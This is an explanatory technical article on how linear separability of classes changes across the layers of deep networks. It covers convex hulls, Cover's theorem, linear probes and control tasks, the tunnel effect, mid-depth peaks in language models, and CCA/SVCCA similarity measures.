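# Measuring linear separability across the layers of deep networks: probes, similarity measures, curvature and manifold capacity

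## What does it mean for a layer to separate classes linearly?

Each layer of a deep neural network computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces an answer such as "cat" or "dog". Two classes of input are linearly separable at a layer if a flat boundary can separate every example of one class from every example of the other. No such boundary separates all photographs of cats from all photographs of dogs in the raw pixels, but one very nearly does in the late layers of a well-trained network. Researchers study how this comes about using trained linear classifiers (probes), scores of how similar two layers are, the curvature of the paths that changing inputs trace through a layer, and manifold capacity, which is the number of classes a layer can keep separable per dimension.

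### Vectors, clouds and hyperplanes

Suppose a layer has N units. For one photograph, each unit has one activation, and the N activations form a vector, or a point in N-dimensional space. The layer's representation of a set of inputs is the set of vectors it produces for them.

All the photographs in one class give a region of points, which neuroscientists call an object manifold. They use "manifold" more loosely than mathematicians, who mean a space that looks flat close up. Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry* that the data usually form a cloud of points because of sparse sampling and noise. The class also doesn't have to be a kind of object. For example, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, group a language model's activations by whether one step of a logic problem comes out true or false,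 which gives two clouds.

A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. In N dimensions, it is the set of points x where w·x + b = 0, for weights w and an offset b. The sign of w·x + b gives the side a point lies on, and a single unit in the next layer can find it by taking the weighted sum w·x and adding b. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, give the same account of the brain, where a downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold. Linear separability therefore means that the next stage can read out the class in one step.

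### Why only the convex hulls matter

The convex hull of a cloud of points is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Separating two manifolds linearly is equivalent to separating their hulls linearly, and Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) build their theory on this fact in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*.

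Two finite clouds are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. If w·x + b is positive at every point of one cloud, it is positive at every weighted average of those points, and so on the cloud's whole hull. In the same way, it is negative on the other hull if it is negative on the other cloud, so the two hulls cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, they have a closest pair of points, and the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between those points separates the hulls.

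Four points are enough to make two classes linearly inseparable. If class A is at (0,0) and (1,1) and class B is at (0,1) and (1,0), the classes share no points, but their convex hulls are the diagonals of a square and cross at (½,½), so no line separates them. Similarly, in three dimensions, two rings linked like a chain never touch, but their hulls overlap, so no plane separates them. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that any continuous map from three-dimensional space to itself that makes such rings linearly separable must also unlink them.

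A typical layer applies weighted sums and then a nonlinear function, and only the nonlinear function can create separability. If a hyperplane separates the classes after the weighted sums, a corresponding hyperplane already separated them before. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper version, in which weighted sums that keep distinct points distinct do not change a graded separability score. To compute the score, they keep all samples of a target class A on one side of a hyperplane, count the fewest samples of the competing class that must remain on that side, divide by the size of A and subtract the result from one. The score is 1 when the classes are separable. For the four points on the square it is 0.5, because any half-plane that holds both A points also holds at least one B point.

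A layer of two units can take the square's points as input and compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. These weighted sums move the A points to (0,−1) and (2,1) and both B points to (1,0), halfway between them, so the classes are still not linearly separable. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero, which moves the A point at (0,−1) to (0,0) and leaves the others in place. The B points are now off the segment between the A points, so a line can separate the classes and the score rises from 0.5 to 1.

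### The untangling hypothesis

The idea that object recognition depends on a chain of such steps comes from vision research. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) starts from the retina, which sends each glimpse to the brain as activity in about a million ganglion cells. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point in this million-dimensional space moves over a curved surface of few dimensions. The surfaces of two faces do not cross, but they lie against each other like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no hyperplane fits between them. The retina's activity contains the information needed to tell the faces apart, but a simple readout cannot use it in that form. On their account, known as the untangling hypothesis, the ventral visual stream, the series of cortical areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), flattens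 and separates the surfaces stage by stage until a hyperplane can divide them.

Their main evidence was a decoding experiment in which linear classifiers identified an object's category from about 200 IT neurons within 300 milliseconds of the image's appearance, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the success came from how IT represents objects rather than from the power of the classifier. However, this comparison is only as good as the model of V1. The article's pictures of untangled faces are weaker evidence still, because DiCarlo and Cox gave their simulated IT neurons the tuning that produces untangling and wrote that they did not know how to generate such responses from real images.

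Later recordings filled some of the gap. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017) compares recorded neurons in V1 and a higher visual area called LL, using 23 views of each object, and reports that object representations are more linearly separable in LL. In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 93 neurons in area V2 of two macaques as the animals judged which way an illusory contour tilted in eight moving-dot patterns. The patterns were defined by three features and sat at the corners of a cube, with left and right tilts interleaved as in a three-dimensional version of the square above. No plane separated the tilts in the three dimensions that encoded these features, but a hyperplane did separate them in the full response, which spread over seven dimensions.

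A network can untangle classes and still keep information about other properties of the objects. DiCarlo and Cox contrasted two separable arrangements, one in which each object's surface collapses to a single point, and one in which the surfaces stay extended but become flat and line up with each other. The flat arrangement still allows a readout of pose or position, and they thought it was closer to real IT cortex. A linear classifier can separate the classes in either arrangement, so its success does not show which one a layer has.

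*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020) applies the hypothesis, with little change, to convolutional networks for image recognition, again with a hyperplane as the readout. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe manifolds that are inseparable in the early and middle layers and separable in the last. Because the final layer of a standard classifier is linear, a network that makes no errors on a set of images must have made every pair of classes in that set linearly separable in the input to that layer. Separability at the top of a classifier therefore follows from its design, whereas in the brain it is an empirical finding. The open question for classifiers is where and how the earlier layers produce it.

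### Cover's theorem

The significance of finding a separating hyperplane depends on how often one would exist by chance. A dichotomy assigns each point to one of two sides, so P points have 2^P dichotomies. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, gave the number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can realise. This result is now known as Cover's theorem, after the version he published in 1965, but the count is older, and Cover traced the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that in N dimensions every subset of N or fewer points is linearly independent. Randomly scattered points satisfy this with probability one.

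Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof as an induction. Write C(P,N) for the number of separable dichotomies of P points in N dimensions, and add one more point. For some of the old dichotomies, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. A slight tilt then puts the point on either side, so each of these yields two dichotomies. Every other old dichotomy yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the dichotomies that double number C(P,N−1). Hence

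$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1),$$

and, since a single point has two separable labellings,

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 dichotomies. If the points lie at angles of 10, 30, 50 and 70 degrees from the horizontal axis, a line through the origin can pass through any of the three gaps between neighbours or leave all the points on one side. Each of these four splits allows two choices of which side is positive, which makes eight dichotomies. A line through the origin cannot produce the other eight, because their labels change more than once as the angle increases. This happens, for example, when the point at 30 degrees has a different label from the other three.

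A hyperplane with an adjustable offset need not pass through the origin, and it behaves like a hyperplane through the origin in N + 1 dimensions. Four points in the plane with no three on a line therefore have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable dichotomies out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that are not separable are the diagonal labelling from earlier and its reverse.

When P is no larger than N, the sum covers every term and all 2^P dichotomies are separable. When P = 2N, the sum covers exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so exactly half the dichotomies are separable; four points in the plane are the case N = 2. The drop around P = 2N gets steeper as N grows, as the formula shows for three sizes of layer:

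| Dimensions N | Separable at P = 1.8N | Separable at P = 2N | Separable at P = 2.2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | about 0.001% |

Cover accordingly proposed two random patterns per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear threshold unit.

### Why a yes-or-no answer says little

Layers in modern networks often have thousands of units, and experimenters often test them on fewer inputs. With 1,000 images and 4,096 units, every labelling of the images is separable if the points are in general position, even a random one. The same effect occurs on a small scale in the V2 experiment, where the eight average responses span seven dimensions. A hyperplane with an offset can separate them under all 256 labellings, so separability does not distinguish the labelling by contour tilt from any other.

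Even raw pixels can pass this test. The faces that DiCarlo and Cox describe as tangled came from images of 120 by 120 pixels, or 14,400 dimensions, where any 14,400 images in general position are linearly separable under any labelling. Tangling is a property of the whole surface of possible views, so a hyperplane that separates a small sample of views can still put the next one on the wrong side. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why a language model would need 96 layers if one hyperplane in 10,000 dimensions can separate almost anything. It argues that Cover's result applies to isolated points in general position, whereas natural data lie on curved, intertwined manifolds. That is right for complete manifolds, but experimenters have only finite samples, and a small sample from a tangled manifold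 may be as easy to separate as random points.

Differences in width also make comparisons between layers unreliable. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) reports that in well-trained models the probability that two classes are linearly separable rises with the number of feature dimensions, so a wide layer may do better than a narrow one without having arranged its classes any better. A graded score does not remove this difficulty. The score of Wei and colleagues distinguishes degrees of failure, but it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever a hyperplane separates the classes, so two layers that both separate them get the same score even if their point clouds are very different.

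### Separability without geometry, geometry without separability

By 2019 researchers had several ways to describe a layer beyond whether it separated classes linearly. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2019) listed linear classifiers, similarity measures and geometric measures such as curvature and geodesics (shortest paths). They objected that none of these made a concrete connection between the separability of classes and the geometry of their representations. If a classifier's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% between two layers, the cloud of points for each class may have shrunk, flattened or moved away from the others, and the accuracy alone can't show which. Similarly, a path through a layer's representations can become straighter without the classes on either side becoming easier to separate. Stephenson and colleagues proposed manifold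 capacity as the missing connection, so they had a reason to emphasize this limitation of the other methods.

The tools differ in what they need as input:

- A linear probe takes one representation together with a class label for every input.
- Similarity measures, which include canonical correlation analysis (CCA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), take two representations of the same inputs and no labels.
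- Curvature and geodesic measures take one representation and no class labels, but the inputs must form a sequence or a continuous family, such as the frames of a video.
- Manifold capacity takes one representation with its inputs grouped into classes, and in its standard form assigns whole classes to the two sides at random.

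## What does a linear probe show at each layer?

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network is left unchanged. Its accuracy measures the degree to which the classes are linearly separable at that layer, where a strict test of separability gives only a yes or no. Plotting this accuracy against depth shows how it changes through the network. In image classifiers, it usually rises from input to output. With other networks or other labels, it can level off early, peak in the middle or fall.

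### How to train a probe

The experimenter freezes the network, runs a set of labelled inputs through it and stores the vector h that the chosen layer produces for each input. The probe has one weight vector and one offset per class, which together form a matrix W and a vector b. It outputs the class probabilities p(h) = softmax(Wh + b), where the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training on M inputs minimises

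$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_{y_i}(h_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where y_i is the correct class of input i. The first term penalises low probabilities for the correct class, and the second, the regulariser, penalises large weights. The boundary between any two classes is the hyperplane on which their scores are equal.

The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs and repeats this for every other layer, with the same inputs and labels. Accuracy on the training inputs would mean little, since by Cover's theorem a linear probe can separate them under any labels if the layer is wide enough.

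Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum and make its layer look worse than it is. Probes also take little compute to train. When Alain and Bengio stored an image classifier's activations on disk, they could process about 6,000 inputs a second, compared with about 100 when they ran the network each time.

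### The rise with depth in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, after each of its 16 blocks. A block's output is a stack of channels, each of which maps one feature's activation across the image. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel into a single number. The share of validation images that the probes misclassified fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block:

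| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The only rise was from 0.76 to 0.77, between blocks 7 and 8. Later blocks have more channels, which gives their probes an advantage, but this can't explain most of the trend, because 0.53 of the total fall of 0.68 came within the four groups of blocks, and the number of channels is constant within each group.

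The same gradual improvement appeared in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and, with one small exception, in a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Even before training, the MNIST network's random weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. An increase in probe accuracy over the first few layers may therefore not come from training at all, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline.

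A layer cannot add information about the class, because it computes its output only from the previous layer's output. When probe error falls from one layer to the next, the information has therefore become easier for a linear classifier to use. Training directly optimizes linear separability only at the last layer, so Alain and Bengio regarded separability in the middle layers as a by-product, but they could not explain why it increased so regularly.

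Probes can also reveal a fault that is not visible in the network's overall performance. Alain and Bengio deliberately built an excessively deep MNIST network, with 128 layers and a connection that carried the input past the first half. The connection made the network trainable, but probes showed no useful signal in the bypassed half, even though its weights were not zero.

### Training every layer to be separable

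Because the last layer needs separable inputs, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, tested whether it is best to make every layer as separable as possible. They built convolutional networks one layer at a time, training each new layer together with an auxiliary classifier on top of it, then freezing the layer before adding the next. With a linear auxiliary classifier, this trains each layer to make its output as linearly separable as it can. In two other versions, the auxiliary classifier had one or two hidden layers, so a small network only had to be able to classify the new layer's output.

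They then probed five-layer networks of all three kinds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Separability rose with depth in all of them. In the networks trained for linear separability, it rose fastest at first but levelled off at a lower value. Small convolutional networks trained on top of the layers improved with depth much more in the other two kinds. The early layers that were best for a linear classifier were therefore not the best inputs for later layers, probably because they had discarded information that later layers could have used.

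The complete networks' accuracies differed in the same direction as the probe results. On ImageNet, the version with linear auxiliary classifiers reached 58.1%, and the other two versions reached 65.7% and 69.7%. These figures are weaker evidence than the probe results because the last auxiliary classifier stays in the finished network, which gives the other two versions extra layers. Those two versions also used batch normalisation, a rescaling step that the first version lacked.

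### Saturation, width and sample size

Probes can't rank layers that have all reached the maximum score. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scores probes on three language models by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On a synthetic benchmark, the AUROC reached 1.000 in several late blocks, so the reported peaks at blocks 28, 20 and 18 are arbitrary. These probes were small nonlinear networks, but linear probes have the same maximum score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of language models during pretraining, reports the peak layer along with the first layer to reach 60% accuracy and the fraction of layers that do so.

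There is no neutral way to compare probes on layers of different widths. In Inception v3, one probed position has 426,320 features and others have only about 4,000. Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, which is about a quarter of the features in the smaller layers but less than 0.3% of those in the largest, and conceded that no simple choice was fair. The number of training inputs also matters, because low accuracy on a wide layer may be due to too little data rather than classes that are hard to separate linearly.

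A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. A probe may also succeed while the network's own output layer still fails. This happens during grokking, when a network generalises long after fitting its training data.

### Control tasks

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy may come from what the probe has learned instead of what the layer encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The paper probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context.

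A control task keeps the same inputs and set of labels but makes the labels meaningless. Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

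On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by just 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising random ones. Even the linear probe had more capacity than the task required, since restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

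Two layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. Probes on an untrained version of the model reached 96.3% accuracy, but their selectivity was only 20.6.

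*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is sound because a control label depends only on the word, so a layer that clearly encodes word identity makes the control task easier for any probe. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe.

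Later studies have adapted the control to the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will work when the experimenters insert it elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

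*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a second network as a control. Its probes on a 70-billion-parameter language model identified prompts that trigger divergent responses, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of up to 0.866. The same probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses, because these prompts are more ambiguous than the others. Only the difference of about 14 points can reflect something specific to the larger model, and according to the paper, part of that difference may come from a more detailed representation of the prompt.

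### The tunnel effect

Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy rose with depth when they probed for the classes the network had learned in training. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that even for these classes accuracy can stop rising early. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this one the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. The boundary is less clear in ResNet-34, where probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 but 98% only at layer 29.

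A probe for the training classes has nearly the same accuracy throughout the tunnel, even though the geometry of the representations changes. In VGG-19, the points of each class move closer to their centre, and the centres move apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, falls to roughly the number of classes.

The change does show up in probes for other classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell through the tunnel along with the rank. A representation compressed into about ten directions can keep what distinguishes the ten training classes but lose much of what distinguishes others. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer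 tunnels and did worse on new classes, which fits this explanation.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which reduced its accuracy on the first five from 92% to 51%. When they restored the tunnel to its state after the first round and retrained only the final classifier, accuracy on those classes rose to 56.1%. A probe attached directly to the extractor reached 74.4%, so the extractor still contained information about the first five classes that the tunnel removed.

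The trained network still depends on its tunnel, since resetting the tunnel's layers to their initial weights badly hurt performance. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the original if they were at least as deep as its extractor.

All these networks were trained on small images with at most 100 classes, and *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) suggests that the effect may weaken with larger data sets. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, where they probed 15 pretrained vision transformers on 18 data sets. They measured how much the best position in the network improved on the usual choice, the output of the last block. The gain was larger for data sets that were harder for the pretrained models, with a rank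 correlation of 0.87, and smaller for models with more pretraining. When they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier as corruption increased. Late layers can therefore lose useful information in large models too, but more pretraining seems to reduce the loss.

Probe results also depended on the position within each transformer block. Each block contains a feedforward network that expands the vector, applies an activation function and shrinks the vector again. The best position to probe was just after this activation function in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and data set, and at the block's output in 5.9%. Some of this advantage may come from the extra dimensions, because the expanded vector is generally wider than the block's output.

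### Peaks in the middle of language models

In language models, the best-performing layer is often well before the last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The tasks include clustering and reranking as well as classification, so not all of the scores measure linear separability.

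Odonnat and colleagues used only linear probes, more than 144,000 across vision and language models, and reached a similar result. For language models, always probing at 60% of the depth gave, on average, 86% of the improvement that an exhaustive search for the best position gave. This fixed position is the output of a normalisation step, which has the same width as the block's output, so extra dimensions can't explain the gain.

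Skean and colleagues attribute the peak to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from the earlier ones. They suggest that the last layers specialise in this prediction and lose general information. As evidence, they probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, but rose all the way to the last layer in the other four, which were not autoregressive.

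Odonnat and colleagues complicate this explanation by finding that on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, intermediate layers outperform the last one even in vision models that are not autoregressive. The two studies may be compatible, since ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs and the advantage of earlier layers grows as the test images differ more from the training data. In that case, both autoregressive training and unfamiliar data can cause a mid-depth peak.

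Other models have no clear peak. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probes for the sentiment of a text in four diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Accuracy levels off in the upper layers, at more than 97% in the two larger models. In SEDD, one of the smaller models, accuracy first drops from 81.5% at layer 0 to 77.8% at layer 4. These profiles fit Skean and colleagues' explanation, but the 70-billion-parameter model in *From Behavior to Mechanism* also has a plateau, with balanced accuracy between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

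The profile also depends on which label the probe predicts. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes for whether a mathematical problem is solvable typically do best in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 16 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and then level off or decline slightly. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the identity of the current token (a word or part of a word) is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around mid-depth. It becomes somewhat easier to read in later layers, then harder again near the end. This pattern probably makes control tasks that assign a random label to each word harder towards mid-depth, which would raise the selectivity of the middle layers even if the real label were no easier to read there.

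### Scoring the degree of separability

Some measures score the separability of a layer directly, without training a probe and testing it on new inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, take every pair of a point a from class A and a point b from class B, and compute the difference a − b. The classes are linearly separable exactly when all these differences lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. When they are not separable, the score is the largest share of differences that can lie on one side:

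$$\mathrm{LS}(A,B)=\max_{\omega}\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\omega\cdot(a-b)>0}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

A pair counts if the direction ω ranks a above b, so the score equals the highest AUROC any linear classifier can reach on these points.

This score differs from others when six points lie on a line in the order B, B, A, B, A, A. It is 8/9, because eight of the nine pairs of an A point and a B point are in the right order. The best single threshold has an accuracy of 5/6. The directional score of Wei and colleagues is 2/3, because it must keep every A point on one side, and one of the three B points remains on that side. Wei and colleagues prove that their score never exceeds the best linear accuracy. Zhang and colleagues state the same of theirs, but in this example it is 8/9, which is higher than 5/6.

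Finding the best direction exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the direction from one class mean to the other. They also replaced the count of pairs with a ratio of summed distances, which also equals 1 when the classes are separable. They tracked this score as eight kinds of network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars. The score rose and fluctuated with training accuracy and was higher in layers closer to the output. In one network, training first without labels lowered the score below that of the raw images, and training with labels then raised it quickly.

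The approximation fixes the direction in advance, which had the unintended benefit of letting the score vary. For the larger networks, Zhang and colleagues computed the score from 500 images, and by Cover's theorem the exact score in a layer with at least 500 units would typically have been 1 throughout training.

Wei and colleagues applied their score to a vision transformer trained on 200 classes of small photographs, testing each class against all the others on the full training set. They searched for good hyperplanes, so their estimates are lower bounds, but an estimate of 1 proves that a class is separable. After 20 epochs of training, they could prove separability for only 6 classes before the activation function in the first block, and for 177 after it. The weighted sums in that block cannot change the exact score, so the jump reflects the activation function, the limits of the search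 or both. From the third block to the twelfth, the count was 177 both before and after the activation function, so the score cannot rank those ten blocks. In the same blocks of the untrained network, the count after the activation function was between 101 and 111.

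## What do CCA, SVCCA and RSA compare?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), its variant SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) each measure how similar two representations of the same inputs are. Because they need no class labels, they can compare any two layers, stages of training or networks, or a network and a brain. The similarity score alone doesn't show whether either representation separates classes linearly. For example, two identical representations get the highest possible score even if cats and dogs aren't linearly separable in either.

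CCA and SVCCA compare the directions along which activations vary, while RSA compares the distances between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a later measure, is similar to RSA but compares inner products instead of distances.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Suppose n inputs pass through one layer with p₁ units and another with p₂ units. The matrix X holds the first layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and Y holds the second layer's in the same form. Both matrices are centred, so every column has a mean of zero.

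CCA finds the weighted sum of the first layer's units, Xw, and the weighted sum of the second layer's units, Yv, that correlate most strongly across the n inputs. It then looks for the next most correlated pair, requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with all earlier ones, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no directions left.

A single matrix calculation gives all the pairs. Let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of the two layers, and let Σ_XY contain the covariances between units of one layer and units of the other. Multiplying a layer's activations by Σ_X^(−1/2) whitens them, so that they have a variance of one in every direction. The covariance matrix between the two whitened layers has a singular value decomposition, which factorises it into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one:

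$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}=U\Lambda V^{\top}.$$

The diagonal entries of Λ are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which lie between 0 and 1. The columns of U and V are the paired directions in the whitened layers, and multiplying them by Σ_X^(−1/2) and Σ_Y^(−1/2) gives the weights w and v. The overall score is usually the mean of the correlations or of their squares.

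Multiplying a layer's activations X by an invertible matrix A changes neither these correlations nor linear separability, because Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w), so the old and new units have the same weighted sums. If two layers have the same width, no redundant units, and canonical correlations all equal to 1, each layer is an invertible linear function of the other on these inputs, and the same dichotomies are separable in both. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the directions that the layers don't share may or may not be the ones that separate the classes.

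Researchers disagree about whether this invariance is desirable. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted it because it allows comparisons between layers and networks whose units have no natural correspondence. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accepted that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights, but pointed out that such maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. But two networks that share only their high-variance directions get the same CCA score as two that share only an equal number of low-variance ones.

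### SVCCA and the order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues also regarded many low-variance directions as noise. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of each layer and keeps only the leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to the reduced layers and averages the correlations.

They illustrate the need for SVCCA's first step with a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C, that each contain A's 50 directions. The other 150 directions are noise in B but useful in C. CCA between A and B or between A and C gives 50 correlations of 1, so it can't distinguish B from C. If the noise has low variance, SVCCA's first step reduces B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200. But SVCCA then averages the correlations over the smaller layer's 50 directions, which gives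 1 in both cases, so only the number of retained directions distinguishes B from C.

Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs from different starting weights and ran SVCCA on corresponding layers. When they projected a fully connected layer of 512 units onto the 25 highest-ranked directions, without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 dimensions. They needed far more units to match that accuracy when they chose units at random or kept the most active ones. So most of what the network's readout needs from this layer lies in a small subspace that the two networks share.

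The SVCCA paper also compared each layer during training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, apart from the very top ones. This suggested freezing the layers one by one during training, starting nearest the input, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

The application closest to a linear probe compares a layer with the network's output score for a single class. There is then only one canonical correlation, which is the correlation between the score and its best linear prediction from the layer. Raghu and colleagues tracked this correlation across the layers of a residual network trained on ImageNet, using the classes for fire engine, two terrier breeds and two husky-like breeds. It rose earlier in the network for the fire engine than for the dogs, and the curves for the two breeds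 in each pair were almost identical. This analysis doesn't need image labels, but it measures how well a layer linearly predicts the network's own class score, so it is informative about the true classes only to the extent that the network is accurate.

### Weighting the correlations

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) studied which canonical directions matter by comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled best by the middle of training stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled least soon became uncorrelated with their earlier state. A plain average of the correlations counts both groups equally and so underestimates how much of the important structure two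 layers share.

Projection-weighted CCA replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable, scaled to unit length, and x_j is the vector of unit j's activations over all inputs, then

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|.$$

A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the first layer's activity. The weights come from only that layer, so swapping the two layers can change the score. In tests on artificial data with a known mixture of shared signal and noise, the weighted average remained accurate over a wide range of mixtures. The plain mean fell as the share of noise dimensions grew, and SVCCA did better than the plain mean but worse than the weighted average.

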